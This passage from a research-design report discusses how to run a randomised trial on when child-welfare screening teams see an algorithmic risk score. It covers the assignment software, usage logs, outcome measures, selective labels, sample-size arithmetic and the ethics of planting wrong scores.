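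The software should reveal the arm only after a supervisor has fixed the team's members and its list of referrals, so that no one can assign difficult cases to the routine they prefer. A random draw is also harder to guess than an alternating schedule.

### Recording what teams actually do

A team in the end-of-process arm might open the score early, and a team in the upfront arm might not look at it until it has read the file. The software should withhold the score until the team reaches the right step. It should also log when someone opens the report, each family record and the score, and when someone saves each judgement.

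The Colorado researchers originally planned to require teams to write the score in the case document, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's public register of experiments. Such a note can confirm that a team saw the score, but not when. A log gives the time but can't show whether anyone was paying attention. Recording a sample of meetings would help to check this.

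The main analysis should compare teams by the arm they were assigned to, even if they didn't follow its timing. Suppose teams in the end-of-process arm tend to open the score early when a case is confusing. If the researchers dropped those cases, the arm would be left with easier referrals and look more accurate than it was. Keeping every referral in its assigned arm avoids this bias and shows what the county can expect if it adopts a routine that some teams will not follow.

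If many teams don't follow their assigned timing, comparing the arms will understate the effect of following it. The researchers should therefore publish how often teams in each arm saw the score at the assigned time. If a third of the teams assigned to judge first had already seen the score, a small difference between the arms would be weak evidence that timing has little effect.

### What to measure

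| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the score | How much more often teams screen in as the score rises | Teams can agree with a score they never saw |
| Accuracy | Missed children and needless investigations | Nobody knows what would have happened to investigated children otherwise |
| Time | Minutes spent searching, reading and deliberating | A short meeting may be efficient or careless |
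| Information searched | Records opened and facts written down | Opening more records does not mean finding more |
| Disparities | Decisions and errors by race and other groups | Small groups give imprecise results |
| Later harm | Hospital visits for injuries and suspected maltreatment | Serious injuries are rare |

The software should calculate a score for every referral, including those in the arm where teams never see it. Wang and Baiocchi call this "silent" deployment. It lets researchers measure how far teams agree with the score without seeing it, and subtract that from the agreement in the other arms.

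Revision rates are not a valid way to compare the arms, because teams in the upfront and mid-process arms make no first judgement to revise. The workplace experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) showed its recommendations after a first choice to make it possible to tell whether advice changed a decision or merely matched it. Treating the revision rate in those two arms as zero would make the score look harmless where it might have the most influence.

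The final decisions provide a fairer comparison. Suppose teams without a score screen in 55% of high-scoring referrals, teams that see it last finish at 60%, and teams that see it first finish at 65%. The early score then moved the rate by 10 points and the late one by 5, although only the second group has any recorded revisions. (The fourth arm would show how much of the 5 came from reconsidering.)

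Rosbach and colleagues collected first estimates in an earlier session. Screeners could work this way with practice cases but not with live referrals, because a county can't wait weeks to decide whether a child is safe.

Researchers should name one main outcome before the trial begins. With six outcomes and several comparisons, some differences may look significant by chance. The Colorado trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists dozens of measures, from the number of characters teams typed to children's truancy. The Colorado researchers added detailed plans for the hospital data in September 2022, after seeing the codebooks but before receiving the records. They never obtained the school records they had hoped to use.

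Racial disparities are worth measuring even when a trial is too small to show clearly how display timing affects them. The Colorado county recorded 3.6% of the children in its trial as Black, and race was missing for 29%. With the same 3.6%, a trial of 7,000 referrals would have about 63 concerning Black children in each of the four arms. A county like this one would need to pool its results with others to learn whether early display widens or narrows racial gaps.

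### Families nobody investigated

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know which decisions were right. An investigator visits each family the team screens in and may find an injury or an empty refrigerator, but nobody visits the families it screens out, so what an investigation would have found remains unknown. This is called the selective-labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe.

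Comparing only the investigated families would not solve the problem. If screeners in one arm sent only the most alarming reports for investigation, investigators would find maltreatment in a large share of their visits, even if the screeners missed many other maltreated children.

Conversely, if an investigated child is never hurt, the child might have been safe all along, or the investigation might have prevented harm.

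*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that a randomised trial can solve part of this problem. In screening, a correct decision is to investigate a child who would otherwise come to harm, or to close the report of a child who would be safe without an investigation. Random assignment makes the share of children who would come to harm without an investigation the same in each arm, apart from chance. Researchers can therefore work out the difference in errors between arms, even though they cannot work out the total for each arm.

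Suppose two arms each have 1,000 referrals, and the researchers follow the children whom each arm screened out:

| | Upfront | End-of-process |
|---|---|---|
| Screened out | 500 | 520 |
| Screened out and later harmed | 30 | 40 |
| Screened out and not harmed | 470 | 480 |

The upfront arm missed 10 fewer children. It also closed 10 fewer reports about children who were safe. Both arms started with the same number of such children, so the upfront arm must have investigated 10 more of them needlessly. In general:

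difference in errors = (missed, upfront − missed, late) − (safely closed, upfront − safely closed, late)

Here that is (30 − 40) − (470 − 480), or zero. The two arms made the same number of errors, but of different kinds. If the county considers a missed child worse than a needless investigation, it should prefer the upfront arm.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to the Dane County trial. The judge agreed with the tool's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when it was available (standard error 2.0), but the share of wrong decisions did not change significantly, which measuring agreement alone would not have shown.

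The method assumes that the timing of the score affects children only through the screening decision. This assumption could fail if a team that saw a score of 19 at the start marked the investigation as urgent or warned the investigator about the family. The county should withhold the score and the trial arm from investigators and record how urgently each team wants a visit. The method also assumes that one referral's trial arm does not influence decisions about other referrals, so this result too would be distorted if teams applied what they learned in one arm to referrals in the other.

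Hospital records help because they cover children whether or not anyone investigated them. A new referral depends on somebody calling again, and a removal depends on the county's own decisions, but a hospital records a broken arm regardless of both. Statewide records also cover families who move to another county.

Evidence links risk scores to injuries treated in hospital. *Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate*, in Contemporary Pediatrics, reports 2.0 abuse-related injury encounters per 1,000 high-risk children and 0.2 per 1,000 low-risk children. The scores had no link with cancer, which one would not expect maltreatment to cause.

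The Colorado researchers similarly used cancer admissions as a check on their trial. If access to the score had appeared to change these admissions, the researchers would have had reason to suspect that access had changed how families used hospitals. They also excluded hospital visits in the first 30 days after a referral, because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for an old, untreated problem, and counting those visits would have made investigations look harmful.

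Hospital records do not capture hunger, fear or untreated injuries. They also cannot show what would have happened to an investigated child without the investigation. But researchers can compare average harm across all the children in each arm, including those screened in, without judging which individual decisions were right.

### How many referrals the trial needs

Suppose the main outcome is agreement with the score, meaning that a team screens in referrals above a cut-off and screens out the rest. The researchers want to be able to detect a rise from 60% agreement with late display to 65% with early display. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference in either direction when none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of this size. The standard formula is:

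referrals per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.60)² ≈ 1,470

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%.

This treats each referral as independent, but one meeting's decisions tend to resemble each other, because the same people make them. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance, from 0 for none to 1 when every decision in a meeting is the same. With five referrals per meeting and a correlation of 0.05, the trial needs to be larger by this factor:

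1 + (5 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.2

Each arm then needs about 1,760 referrals, or 352 meetings. The correlation is a guess, and the county should check it against its past decisions. If the correlation were 0.10, each arm would need about 2,055 referrals.

These figures are for a comparison of two arms. All four arms together would need about 7,040 referrals and 1,408 meetings, which would take two or three teams two to three years if each team handled five referrals every weekday. The Colorado trial randomised children from 2,832 referrals in 17 months, and Baron and colleagues had 4,752 child referrals in 14 months. If the researchers tested three comparisons and tightened the significance threshold to allow for this, each arm would need about a third more referrals.

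This trial could still miss a realistic effect. Five points is close to the 5.6-point rise in the Dane County judge's agreement when a recommendation was available at all, and changing the timing may well have a smaller effect. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists differed by only 2 points between timings. Detecting a rise from 60% to 62% would require about 11,200 referrals per arm, which would take six to nine years in the same county even with only two arms.

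The county could learn more from each referral by asking for probabilities as well as decisions. A move from 20% to 25% shows that the score had some influence, even if the team closes the report both times. Several counties could also run the same trial and pool their results.

If four arms are too many, the county should start with upfront and end-of-process display, the two options it is choosing between. It could not then separate the score's effect from the effect of reconsidering, but two arms of adequate size are more useful than four small ones. The Colorado researchers made a similar compromise. They had planned to test a score, an explanation of the score, and both together against no tool, but the agency asked them to test only the score.

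Detecting a difference in serious harm requires far more children. Even if all 1,760 children in an arm were at high risk, they would have only three or four abuse-related injury encounters at a rate of 2.0 per 1,000. A trial of timing would have to combine several kinds of hospital visit, as the Colorado trial did, and could still detect only a large difference.

### Wrong scores and simulated cases

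Researchers should not plant wrong scores in live referrals, even though comparing how many of them teams in each arm catch would be the most direct test of automation bias. A falsely low score could lead a team to close a report about a child in danger, and a falsely high one could send an investigator to a family for no reason. The families could not consent, and warning them would not undo the harm.

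The fourth arm raises a milder version of this problem, because it withholds a score that might protect a child. Researchers could show the score after the team records its second-look decision, and let the team change that decision before it takes effect. No family would then lose the benefit of the score. But the researchers could no longer compare later harm between the last two arms, and teams might treat the second look as a formality.

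Planting errors is safer in simulated cases than in live ones. Researchers could take closed referrals, change the identifying details and attach a stranger's jail record to one father in the files. Because they planted the mistake, they would know whether a team had found it. If they instead asked teams to predict what happened in the original cases, they could not check all the predictions, because the county never learned what was happening in many of the homes it did not visit.

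The share of wrong scores should be close to the live tool's error rate. Raji and Liu's model implies that people who see many errors will stop relying on the tool, which could make early display look safer than it is. If the researchers tell staff how accurate the scores are, the figure should be correct for the cases used, unlike the figure in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment. Staff should know beforehand that some scores may be wrong, and learn afterwards which ones were. The county should not use the results to judge individual employees.

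About three-quarters of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed took place in a laboratory or used invented or simplified cases. Such trials cannot reproduce some of the pressures that might make timing matter. A team that closes a simulated report need not worry that a child will be hurt, or that a supervisor will ask why it ignored a score of 19. It also has no other families waiting and knows it is being tested, so it may check more carefully than usual. A one-afternoon session also cannot show what happens after a year of seeing the score first. Only 51 of the 274 trials examined whether the effect of an aid changed with repeated use or persisted after people lost access to it.

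A live trial can still provide some evidence about how screeners handle wrong scores, without deliberately introducing errors. When the county later discovers mistakes in its records, researchers could compare the displayed scores with corrected ones, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did in Allegheny County. They should base the corrected scores only on information available on the day of the referral. Because the timing of the display was randomly assigned to each team, they could then compare how well screeners in each arm handled scores that turned out to be wrong. They should check old records the same way in every arm, including the records of families nobody investigated, because investigations are one of the ways a county discovers its mistakes.
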